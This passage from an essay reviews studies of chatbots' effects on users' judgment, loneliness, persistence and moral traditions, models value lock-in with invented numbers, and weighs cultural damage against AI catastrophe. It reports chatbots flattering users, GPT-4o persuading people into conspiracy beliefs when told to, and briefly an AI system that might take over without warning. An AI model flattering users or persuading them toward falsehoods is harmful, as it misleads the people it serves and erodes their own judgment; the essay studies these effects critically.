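In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs up than average. The ratings fell below average when users had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it, but stayed above average when they had come to believe something false. This is to be expected, since people who believe something false don't realize it's false. So a company can't rely on customers' ratings to find this kind of damage.

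These rates are good evidence against the idea that chatbots are taking over most people's minds, at least among one company's users. They are weaker evidence against Conti's fear about students who ask a chatbot whether equality matters more than liberty. To count as severe, a user had to hand over moral judgment systematically, for example by trusting nobody else's ethical guidance. A student who asked once would probably count as mild or not at all, even if half the students in the country did the same. The researchers also don't treat losing a skill as disempowering in itself, as when a navigator with GPS forgets how to steer by the stars. By that standard, a man who can no longer write a letter of condolence, but is happy with the ones his chatbot writes, would not count as disempowered, though Vallor would say he has lost a moral skill.

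The study also has ordinary limits. Claude classified the conversations, though its ratings were usually close to human ones. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would usually miss later regrets, because someone who regretted a message a week later would rarely go back and tell the chatbot. Signs of trouble became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the AI changed, the users changed, or people became more willing to confide in it.

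### Companions and other people

In a week-long study reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each day's chat with an AI companion. But people in the control condition also became less lonely during the week, perhaps just because someone kept asking them about their loneliness.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a much larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no comparison group without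 a chatbot, so the season could have caused both changes.

The comparison between versions of ChatGPT is sounder because participants were assigned to them at random. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This counts slightly against the view that AI does more harm the more human it seems. Newspapers paid more attention to the finding that the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) likewise reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower well-being through less contact with people, but this does not establish causation.

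Guingrich and Graziano did include people who used no AI. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), they assigned people either to chat every day with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games. The trial had 183 participants and lasted 21 days, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), and Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming than Replika. But a trial averaging about ninety people per group has a good chance of detecting only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily miss the small changes that Boyd worries about.

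*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a different result from a trial in which 306 people gave up AI for two weeks and 319 gave it up for one day. The two-week group became less lonely, by about 0.1 on the study's measure, and spent more time with others, but worked no more or less than before. This trial is closer to ordinary life than one that makes people chat with AI for five minutes a day, because it concerns AI that people already used. But the participants knew what they had given up and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Giving up any daily habit for two weeks also frees time, so they might have spent just as much time with others if they had given up television instead.

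There is some evidence that chatbots replace a little human company, but not much that they make people lonelier. The first effect matters more for the argument about character, because people learn patience and tact mainly from each other, and someone could lose that practice without feeling lonely.

### Giving up sooner

Schools offer the best evidence on how AI affects effort. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand pupils practising mathematics at a Turkish high school. Some worked with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and some with only their books. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but when its users then took an exam without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had used only books. The pupils who got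 hints did even better in practice and showed almost none of this loss. The study covered only one school and one subject, but the exam did test what pupils could do alone.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people keep trying as well as whether they succeed. Americans recruited online worked through about a dozen fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, compared with 74 per cent solved and 11 per cent skipped among people who had worked alone throughout.

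Part of that difference came from how participants were screened. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who couldn't do simple fractions, but such people in the AI group could get answers from the sidebar and stay in. In the second experiment, with 667 recruits, the researchers tested everyone beforehand and gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which they also later removed. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 per cent of the problems and the control group 77 per cent. The AI group skipped 10 per cent and the control group 7 per cent, a difference that could have been chance.

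How people used the AI seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. Most of the AI group, 61 per cent, said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved only 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect what they were like to begin with. The few who had the AI and ignored it solved 89 per cent, more than any other group, and ignoring it is unlikely to have improved their arithmetic.

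Working on fraction problems is only distantly related to virtue. The participants also earned the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it, so they had no financial reason to persist. Still, most of the practices that critics want to protect require people to keep going after something stops being easy, and these participants had used AI for only about ten minutes. The effect could matter a great deal if it builds up with use, but it is a minor aftereffect if it disappears by the next morning.

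### Talking people round

AI can also improve people's judgment, even on subjects where other people usually fail to change their minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked about two thousand Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A version of GPT-4 then argued against those reasons for three rounds, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still down two months later. Most studies that found harm had much shorter follow-ups. The study mainly measured what people said they believed, and its sample did not include believers who would never agree to such a conversation.

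In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine in a setting closer to self-government. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and their views moved closer together. The statements also gave weight to the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's view. The team got similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members were chosen to resemble the British population.

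Agreement doesn't make a group right, and these groups had no budget to spend and didn't have to face neighbours afterwards. Mill might also have worried that governing themselves teaches people to work out what an opponent could accept, and here the Habermas Machine did most of that for them. But most citizens never get to practise that skill on strangers, and an evening with the machine probably involves more thought about other people's views than an evening of arguing online.

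In later experiments, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. It raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and participants rated the AI more favourably when it argued for the theory. It was much less effective at misleading people when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

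### Why the same model helps and harms

Bastani's pupils, Cheng's quarrelling friends and Costello's believers all used versions of the same few models, but with different instructions from the researchers. The helpful versions made people face something they would probably have avoided, while the harmful versions let them avoid it, whether it was the next step in a problem, the other side of a quarrel, or a fact that didn't fit. The Habermas Machine partly passes this test, because it makes people respond to a statement that includes their opponents' views, but it also spares them from writing one.

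This supports Boyd's view that different kinds of AI incline people in different directions, against Conti's view that human-like AI does harm regardless of who builds it. It is also a problem for defenders of AI, because in the studies where AI helped, researchers had usually chosen the design. When participants could choose, most of Liu's asked for answers, and Cheng's preferred the flattery. A company that sells a more demanding AI therefore depends on customers being willing to pay for one that contradicts them.

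Ordinary training doesn't seem to solve this either. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people would rate highly. *Who's in Charge?* tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers had a chatbot write up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult requests and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as likely to take over the user's judgment as replies picked at random. Developers who wanted chatbots to hand such decisions back to the user would have to aim for that deliberately.

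### What a month can't show

A fifteen-minute experiment can't show what years of use will do, though critics of AI often treat these findings as early signs of it. Over time, people may learn to discount flattery from AI, as most adults do with salesmen, or they may get used to it and start to find honest friends rude.

These studies also provide limited evidence about everyday conduct. Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people were to apologise, not whether they did. Köbis and colleagues did measure real lies, but these were told to a stranger about a die roll, for small sums. Their results don't show whether someone who turns a dial towards profit would also cheat a long-standing business partner. Psychologists have linked cheating at dice to fare-dodging and deceptive selling, so the game has some value as a guide. But it shows only that people are more dishonest while playing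 through a machine, not that doing so makes them more dishonest afterwards.

The hardest step is inferring effects on a society from effects on individuals. The Indonesian villages Olken studied coped well with fewer people at meetings, so a society can be sturdier than its members' habits suggest, but it can also be more fragile. In the theoretical study *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), using AI doesn't change anyone's preferences. Moral AI does change which actions are possible and how much each type of person gains from them, so the mix of types in the population changes over time.

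Suppose honest traders have always done well because customers seek them out. Then everyone gets an AI agent that keeps every bargain. A cheat's agent is now as reliable as an honest trader's, so honesty no longer brings in business, and parents have one less reason to teach it. An experiment on individuals would find no effect, because the agent made nobody less honest. The agents' design also matters. Some theorists distinguish AI that cooperates with everybody from AI that cooperates only with people who cooperate in return, and the second kind would keep some of the old reward for good conduct.

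### A study that could tell us more

A better test would follow whole communities for years and measure what people do. Since every town already has chatbots, researchers could randomise a choice institutions still have to make, such as which AI assistant a school gives its pupils.

A state that wants to put an AI assistant in all its secondary schools but can't afford to do it at once could decide the order by lottery. A third of the schools would start immediately with a version that answers whatever pupils ask, a third would start with one that gives hints and asks questions, and a third would wait three years. Every school would eventually get the assistant, which would make the plan easier to defend to parents. Some Italian towns got Berlusconi's television channels about three years before others, and that head start was long enough to have detectable effects on adults decades later.

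The trial would need to be large. If 30 per cent of young adults would normally belong to a club, union or charity, and the researchers wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 27 per cent, they would need about 3,500 unrelated people in each of the two groups being compared. But pupils at the same school resemble each other, so the researchers would have to multiply that number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of pupils followed per school and *ρ* measures how alike they are. With a hundred pupils per school and *ρ* at 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98. Each group would then need about 10,600 pupils, or 106 schools, and the whole trial would need about 320 schools, which a big American state could supply.

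The researchers should rely on records and staged tests more than on questionnaires. Electoral rolls show who voted, and charities have records of who volunteered. The researchers can also leave wallets around each school's neighbourhood and count how many are returned, as economists have done in cities across the world. Former pupils could play the dice game, lend money to a stranger in a trust game, and read a local budget and say what they would cut. They should do some of these tasks with AI and some without, because judging badly only without an assistant is a different problem from judging badly all the time. The researchers would also have to visit institutions such as local councils to find out whether they get worse if former pupils stop going to meetings.

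Randomising whole schools can also show how AI affects shared customs. A Confucian would point out that one pupil can't keep up a custom that all her classmates have dropped, and a trial that assigns pupils one by one would miss this. A trial could also randomise whole towns, but that would cost much more.

Pupils in the waiting schools would still use chatbots at home, which would shrink the differences between the groups. A finding of no effect would therefore apply only to the schools' assistant, not to AI in general. Shorter trials could help to test other uses of AI. Researchers could pay people to give up AI for a year instead of a fortnight and check how they treat their families and neighbours. They could also vary one trait of a model at a time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a model sought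 a relationship with its user, and assigned 2,028 British adults to different strengths for conversations every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation, so the team could separate the effect of the model's manner from the effect of repeated use.

The results from the schools would come late, because a student who starts at fourteen won't be a settled voter or a parent for another ten or fifteen years. By then the assistant she used will be obsolete, so the trial would be worth running only if it tested a design choice that developers of future products will also face, such as whether to give people the answer or make them look for it.

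## Whether AI would dissolve moral traditions or fix them in place

A moral tradition survives only if each generation passes it to the next, which takes far longer than any experiment on chatbot users has lasted. Critics disagree about how AI will affect traditions over that time. Some, including Conti, expect traditions to dissolve into private taste as machines tailor stories and advice to each person. Others fear *value lock-in*, in which one set of values becomes so fixed that later generations cannot revise it. A simple model of how children acquire their values can produce either outcome.

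### How children acquire their values

*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models a child who starts without values and is first exposed to the family's values. The parents pass these on with probability *d*. Otherwise, the child copies a random member of society, such as a teacher or a friend. If a share *q* of people hold a tradition, a child from a family that holds it adopts it with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*. When nearly everyone holds the tradition, most children will pick it up even if their parents do nothing.

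Parents make an effort because of what Bisin and Verdier call "imperfect empathy". They care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own values. A devout mother may see that her son is happy as an atheist and still think he has missed what matters most. While he is young, she can raise *d* by spending more time with him or by choosing his school and neighbourhood.

How hard parents try to pass on their values depends on how many people around them share those values. A Greek Orthodox family in a small Norwegian town may drive an hour to church every Sunday and teach the children Greek on Saturdays, while the same family in Thessaloniki could leave much of that to the neighbours. If small groups try harder than large ones, a shrinking tradition eventually stops shrinking, and society settles into a lasting mix. Models in which values spread only by making people richer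 or more fertile tend to end in uniformity instead. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, a later survey by Bisin and Verdier, points to "pervasive evidence" that ethnic and religious traits persist across generations. Anyone who expects AI to dissolve traditions therefore has to explain why parents couldn't resist it as they have resisted other influences.

### Adding AI to the model

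The best explanation is that Bisin and Verdier's children copy other people, so the outside influence on them reflects what people around them believe. A chatbot's influence need not. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a share *m* of outside influence comes from AI, which favours the tradition with weight *a*, and the rest still comes from people. If all families are equally good at passing on their outlook, then

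next *q* = *q* + (1 − *d*)*m*(*a* − *q*).

The change depends on how many children look outside the family, how much of the influence they find there comes from AI, and how far the AI's leaning differs from society's. The table shows the percentage of people who hold the tradition, assuming that half hold it at the start, half of outside influence comes from AI, and *a* is 0.1.

| Families | Now | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
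|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pass on their outlook with *d* = 0.6 | 50 | 42 | 35.6 | 30.5 | 10 |
| All pass on their outlook with *d* = 0.3 | 50 | 36 | 26.9 | 21.0 | 10 |
| The tradition's families raise *d* to 0.8, others stay at 0.6 | 50 | 49 | 48.1 | 47.3 | 40 |

Stronger families slow the decline in the first two cases, but the share still ends at 10 per cent because that is the AI's leaning. The long-run share changes only when the tradition's families try harder than everyone else, and then the tradition keeps most of its original share. Families may find this difficult, because choosing a good neighbourhood or school protects a child from other people's influence but not from that of a chatbot, which is the same everywhere.

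The first two cases also show how AI could both dissolve a tradition and fix values in place. For the first few generations, people would see the tradition fade. Once its share of the population reached 10 per cent, it would stay there for as long as *a* stayed the same, whatever people learned or argued. A tradition that began with 2 per cent of the population would instead grow to 10 per cent and stay there.

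An AI that learns from its users would behave differently. If *a* always equalled *q*, the AI would change nothing. But if it gave everybody the most common answer, *a* would be 1 for a majority view and 0 for a minority one. With *d* at 0.6, the share of people holding the tradition would rise from 51 to about 75 per cent over three generations in one country and fall from 49 to about 25 per cent in another, although an opinion poll could hardly have detected the initial difference between them.

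The illustration leaves out a great deal. It allows only two outlooks, so nobody can combine them or think of a third. In it, adults never change their minds, and no child leaves a tradition because of a good argument against it. Parents don't react to the decline, although Bisin and Verdier would expect them to. AI also stays outside the home, whereas a father might let a chatbot answer his daughter's questions about death, or use one to relearn prayers he has forgotten. A person either holds the tradition or doesn't, though people can keep a tradition's opinions long after dropping its practices. Nobody has measured *m* or *a*, and AI will change many times over three generations, which is about seventy-five years.

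### Do people who use AI write and think alike?

Some evidence suggests that AI shifts its users' writing and opinions in one direction. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. When a writing assistant's suggestions favoured one side, people's posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that people who wrote essays with a model trained on human feedback produced more similar essays than people who wrote alone. An earlier model without that training had no such effect, so the similarity may come partly from how companies train chatbots to please users.

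*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites both studies, along with others in which opinions became less diverse or biases grew. It warns that much of the evidence comes from artificial laboratory tasks, such as sorting images into two categories.

Similar prose doesn't prove similar morals. Most wedding speeches sounded alike before AI, even though the marriages differed. The shift in opinion that Jakesch and colleagues found is more troubling, but it concerned whether social media is good for society, and few people have deep convictions about that. People would probably hold on harder to their views about God or abortion.

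### The lock-in hypothesis

Most of these experiments examine only AI's influence on people. Qiu and colleagues consider influence in both directions. Companies train chatbots on what people write and which answers they prefer. People then adopt some of the chatbots' views, and companies train the next version on those people's writing and preferences.

Suppose a hundred villagers each slightly suspect that the new doctor is incompetent, and each mentions this to the same chatbot. It tells them all that there is some reason for concern. Each villager takes this as a second opinion, though it partly repeats her own. She becomes surer, and says so the next time she talks to the chatbot.

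In the formal version, *N* − 1 people who never talk to each other estimate an unknown quantity from their own imperfect observations and from what the AI tells them. The AI gives each person's view a weight *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's view a weight *λ*₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Everybody eventually reaches the truth if (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ is at most 1, but if it is more than 1, they are certain to settle confidently on something false. With a hundred people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this false consensus.

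The reason is that fresh observations add evidence at a steady rate, while the loop multiplies confidence. Above the threshold, confidence grows too fast for later evidence to catch up, so mistakes in the early observations become permanent.

This elegant theorem proves that people will not end up exactly right, but not whether they will be wrong by a little or a lot. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a chatbot with millions of users might not pass the threshold. Fact-checking and knowledge that the AI gets from elsewhere counteract the loop. The theorem also assumes that the question has a true answer. The question of whether equality matters more than liberty may not have one, although people could still become far surer of their answer than they have reason to be.

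Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with a hundred artificial people, all played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. They took four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the artificial people consulted an "authority" that they took to be an expert but that actually summarised their own views. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, they began in two camps, and nearly all agreed after 200 rounds. But the simulation introduced no new evidence, the researchers set how much the participants trusted the authority, and copies of one model may agree more readily than people would.

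The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues examined 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics or religion in what users wrote. Variety declined among people using GPT-4 but increased among people using GPT-3.5. The stronger finding is that the trend bent downwards each of the three times the site switched to an updated version of a model. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, ideas became less varied after updates on all six measures, but only two of these declines were statistically significant.

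Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the declines happened. The messages also show only what people raised with a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe. For example, someone who stops asking ChatGPT about Buddhism may have started studying it at a monastery instead.

### More alike and more alone

In Qiu and colleagues' model, people never speak to one another but still come to hold the same belief, which shows how people could become both more uniform and more isolated, as Conti predicts. In a village without chatbots, people who agree have usually talked to each other or listened to the same preacher, whereas people who share an AI can agree without knowing it.

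Giving everyone a personalised AI might not prevent this kind of hardening. Qiu and colleagues argue that it replaces one big echo chamber with a small one for each user. But their formula implies that a small one is harder to create, because with one person and one assistant, *λ*₁*λ*₂ alone has to exceed 1. A woman who gives the assistant's opinions a third of the weight she gives her own would end up in an echo chamber only if the assistant gave her opinions more than three times the weight it gave its own. A well-designed assistant wouldn't do that, but one that a company had trained to agree with its customers might.

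People's customs could also become more varied while their moral outlook becomes more uniform. In a town where every funeral used to have the same hymns, which the mourners knew by heart, each family might now ask a chatbot for a ceremony that suits the dead person. One might have jazz and a poem about fishing, and another a reading from a favourite novel. The mourners might find these ceremonies moving, but they would no longer have hymns they could all sing. An undertaker who attended fifty of them might notice the same phrases about "a life well lived" and the same advice to grieve in one's own way.

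We don't know whether this is happening on any scale. Trials have found at most small changes in how much time AI users spend with other people, and the evidence on uniformity is mostly about writing. The funeral example also has a good side, because many people sat through the old hymns without believing them.

### Who decides what AI favours

In the illustration, the AI's leaning *a* largely determines where a tradition ends up. In practice a few companies choose that leaning, and Pope Leo objects to this in his encyclical. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published long accounts of the values they want their models to have.

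Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, in 2023, was a short set of principles from sources that included the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review. Its replacement, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is about eighty pages long and describes a character more than a set of rules. It asks Claude to respect people's choices about their own lives, including choices Claude wouldn't make, and to avoid encouraging reliance that people would not endorse on reflection. For example, Claude can write the code for someone who just wants a working program, but it should teach someone who has said she wants to learn programming. The document includes communities and traditions among the things Claude should weigh, and warns it against making the world less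 diverse. It also tells Claude to protect society's checks and balances and not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version is organised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent first, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also adds defaults on supporting agency and following social norms. OpenAI had already promised in its *Model Spec* (2025) not to let its models be used for "eroding participation in civic processes". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions line by line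 and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice.

The two companies differ most on how far a model should have moral views of its own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. Models follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in that order of authority. If they chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's idea of the good, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". So a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without moralizing. Anthropic also wants Claude to accept human correction, but within that limit it wants Claude to have good values and act on them.

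Each approach seems more exposed to one of the two dangers. An AI that mostly follows its user's wishes is unlikely to impose a single morality, but it may treat every tradition as one more preference. An AI with a firm character can remind its user of things she would rather forget, but if hundreds of millions of people consult the same character, its blind spots will become common. The contrast between the documents isn't sharp, because OpenAI also has hard rules that no user can change and Anthropic also gives users a good deal of freedom.

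Even a careful effort to be neutral favours some traditions over others. Suppose a nineteen-year-old from a strict Catholic family asks a chatbot whether she has to go to Mass while travelling. It could tell her what the Church requires, ask what feels right to her, or suggest that she ask a priest. The second answer assumes that the question is hers to settle, which her family's tradition denies, although it sounds the most respectful of her autonomy and a liberal Protestant might give it too. If a chatbot answers every such question that way, *a* is low for any tradition that claims authority over its members, even though nobody at the company has anything against Catholics.

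These documents also state intentions, and OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A better way to estimate *a* would be to have testers pose as young people from many traditions and ask a chatbot thousands of everyday questions. Members of each tradition would then judge which way the answers lean.

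### Models for particular traditions

A tradition could also have its own AI. Magisterium AI, for example, uses Church documents to answer questions about Catholic teaching, and cites them. Big AI companies allow this kind of customization. OpenAI, for instance, lets developers set a model's point of view within its safety limits.

In the illustration, suppose children in the tradition's families use an AI with *a* at 0.9 while all other children use one with *a* at 0.1. With *d* at 0.6 and half the population on each side, the tradition holds steady at 50 per cent. But both groups become more closed, because only 12 per cent of children leave their family's outlook in each generation, compared with 20 per cent without any AI. A country in which Catholics, Muslims and secular liberals each grew up with their own AI might keep all its traditions but find it harder to govern itself.

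Somebody also has to decide what the tradition's AI will say. MacIntyre thought a living tradition was partly a long argument among its members about its purpose. A model built from official documents would present the official side of that argument very well, but would include little of the disagreement among ordinary members, such as a woman who runs the parish kitchen and disagrees with the bishop. Most traditions also can't afford to train a large model from scratch, so they would have to adapt a company's model, and their version would probably keep some of the original's tendencies. Still, a believer in a remote place who wants to know why her church fasts may get a better answer from such a tool than from anyone she can reach.

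### When a tradition ought to change

Some moral traditions deserved to decline. For centuries most societies accepted slavery, and people learned to accept it from their parents and neighbours. Chatbots trained in 1750 on the books of the day and on what their customers liked to hear would have defended it. Qiu and colleagues give slavery as an example of the harmful beliefs that a population could lock in. The strongest reason to fear lock-in is that people today are probably wrong about something just as serious without knowing it.

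It is also a reason not to protect every tradition from AI. A girl whose family thinks she should leave school at twelve might learn from a chatbot that other families think differently, as women in Indian villages seem to have learned from cable television.

Traditionalists can reply that the best revisions to a tradition often come from inside it. John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker from New Jersey, spent years visiting Quakers who owned slaves and arguing against slavery from beliefs they shared. In 1776 the Philadelphia Quakers forbade their members to own slaves. Woolman could appeal to those beliefs because his listeners took their religion seriously. If they had regarded it as a matter of taste, they could have dismissed his argument by saying that they preferred to keep their slaves.

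Woolman also needed a society that let an unpopular view survive long enough to spread. An AI that gave everyone the most common answer would have made this harder, since it would have told young Quakers in 1740 that owning slaves was compatible with their faith. An AI that gave minority views somewhat more weight than their share of the population would have helped him. In the illustration, this happens when *a* stays at 0.1 for a view that only 2 per cent of people hold. But a designer can't reserve this help for the views that later generations will admire, so the last defenders of slavery would have benefited from it too.

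## How to weigh cultural damage against catastrophe

A legislator may fear both that AI will kill everyone and that it will slowly weaken her country's morals, but she has limited time and money for both. Officials often rank dangers by multiplying how likely each one is by how bad it would be. For these two, the ranking also depends on how long the damage would last, which depends on whether people would notice it and could repair it.

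### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a century is worth 1 if everything people value survives in it, so that the next ten centuries are worth up to 10. A 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything at the start would then carry an expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. A 40 per cent chance of cultural damage that takes away 15 per cent of what people value would carry an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 for every century the damage lasts.

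If people recovered after two centuries, the loss from the cultural damage would be 0.12, less than the loss from the catastrophe. If they never recovered, it would be 0.6, three times the loss from the catastrophe. The two losses would be equal if the damage lasted about 3.3 centuries, or if people recovered gradually, repairing about 29 per cent of the remaining damage each century.

All of these numbers are invented, and the ranking is sensitive to them. The table below changes only the chance of catastrophe.

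| Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost | How long cultural damage must last to cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.7 centuries |
| 2% | 0.2 | 3.3 centuries |
| 3% | 0.3 | 5 centuries |
| 5% | 0.5 | 8.3 centuries |
| 10% | 1.0 | More than ten centuries |

If the chance of catastrophe is above 6 per cent, its expected harm is greater than that of even permanent cultural damage. Dung, who expects AI to disempower humanity by 2100, would therefore put catastrophe first however long the cultural damage lasted. Forecasters in one tournament were less pessimistic, putting the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Nobody has a comparable estimate for the 15 per cent, and it's hard to see how anyone could get one. If Conti thought the loss from cultural damage would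 be half of what matters, the two risks would be equal after a century.

The choice of ten centuries is also arbitrary. Over a hundred centuries, the loss would be 2 from the catastrophe and 6 from permanent cultural damage, but still only 0.12 from cultural damage that lasted two centuries. Someone who cares about the distant future should therefore worry about cultural damage mainly if people can't repair it. Longtermists, who think that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, often name AI as the leading threat to human survival this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the arguments for that threat are weak, other causes become relatively more attractive. Its examples are poverty, global health and climate change, but preventing a lasting loss of self-government could also be one of those causes.

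The calculation so far treats the risks as separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Suppose moral damage raised a society's chance of catastrophe from 2 to 4 per cent. This would add 0.4 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.08 to the expected harm from that damage. With the 0.12 for two centuries of damage, the total would be 0.2, the same as for the original risk of catastrophe. So even someone who cares only about survival has some reason to protect civic character, though nobody knows whether the effect is anywhere near this large.

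### Harms that are hard to notice

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 risks from AI over the next five years. Overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. But it ranked only twentieth when those with relevant knowledge rated how severe each risk would be.

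Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have cared about something the severity scale didn't fully capture. The scale included damage to democratic norms, but the researchers concede that its thresholds may be easier to imagine for an attack than for gradual social change. Five years is also too short to measure slow damage. A pastor who started using AI for his sermons in 2025 would be only halfway through Boyd's ten years when those five years ended. One expert wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", which would make it hard to reverse by the time people noticed it.

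The experts' figures for catastrophe can't go into the table either. They gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, and a civilisation can recover from either. The panel may also have been unusually worried, since experts who volunteer for such surveys often are.

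Cultural damage is worse when it is hard to detect, because repair starts later. If people take a century to notice the damage and another to undo it, half of the harm comes from the delay in noticing it. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests why researchers may be slow to look. Companies prioritize harms that the law already covers, such as hate speech, and academic researchers tend to follow the companies' priorities. A gradual loss of skill breaks no law, so companies have no legal duty to report it.

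People have plenty of time to respond to cultural damage but little evidence of it, whereas loss of control could leave them too little time. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face is easy to spot, but a system capable of taking over might give no warning, or give it too late for people to act.

### Whether a society can repair its morals

Some societies have recovered quickly from cultural damage. In the first half of the eighteenth century, Londoners drank so much cheap gin that reformers feared for the city's poor. After Parliament tightened the law in 1751 and grain became more expensive, consumption fell sharply within about ten years. West Germany built a stable democracy after twelve years of Nazi rule. Its first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, took office at seventy-three and already had experience of constitutional government, having been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis removed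 him. West Germany also had foreign armies on its soil and received considerable outside help.

Other damage has lasted much longer. The economists Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that Africans whose ancestors belonged to the peoples most heavily raided for slaves still trust their neighbours, and even their relatives, less than other Africans do. During the slave trade, neighbours and relatives sometimes sold one another into slavery, so distrust was sensible. It seems to have persisted for more than a century after the trade ended.

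A few losses are complete. For about a thousand years, Greeks went to Eleusis, near Athens, to be initiated into a rite that many of them described as the most important experience of their lives. Initiates kept it secret, the sanctuary closed in the fourth century, and nobody now knows exactly what happened there. Unlike Hebrew, which people could still read, the rite depended on people performing it, as many moral traditions do. Connerton would have expected it to be harder to recover than Hebrew, even from a full written account.

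If cultural damage from AI lasted about as long as the damage in most of these examples, catastrophe would be the greater risk on the invented numbers. But past recoveries relied on people whom the damage hadn't reached, such as Adenauer or the foreign governments that helped West Germany. AI could affect every country at once and remain in use for generations. A tradition might then not recover until somebody changed the AI, as in the earlier illustration of how children acquire values. That would require people who noticed the loss, regretted it, and still had enough influence over companies or governments to get the AI changed. If gradual disempowerment had removed that influence, the damage could be permanent.

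History may also make repair look easier than it is, because we hear about recoveries from the people who celebrated them, while many traditions must have vanished without a record.

### Socrates and the ship's pilot

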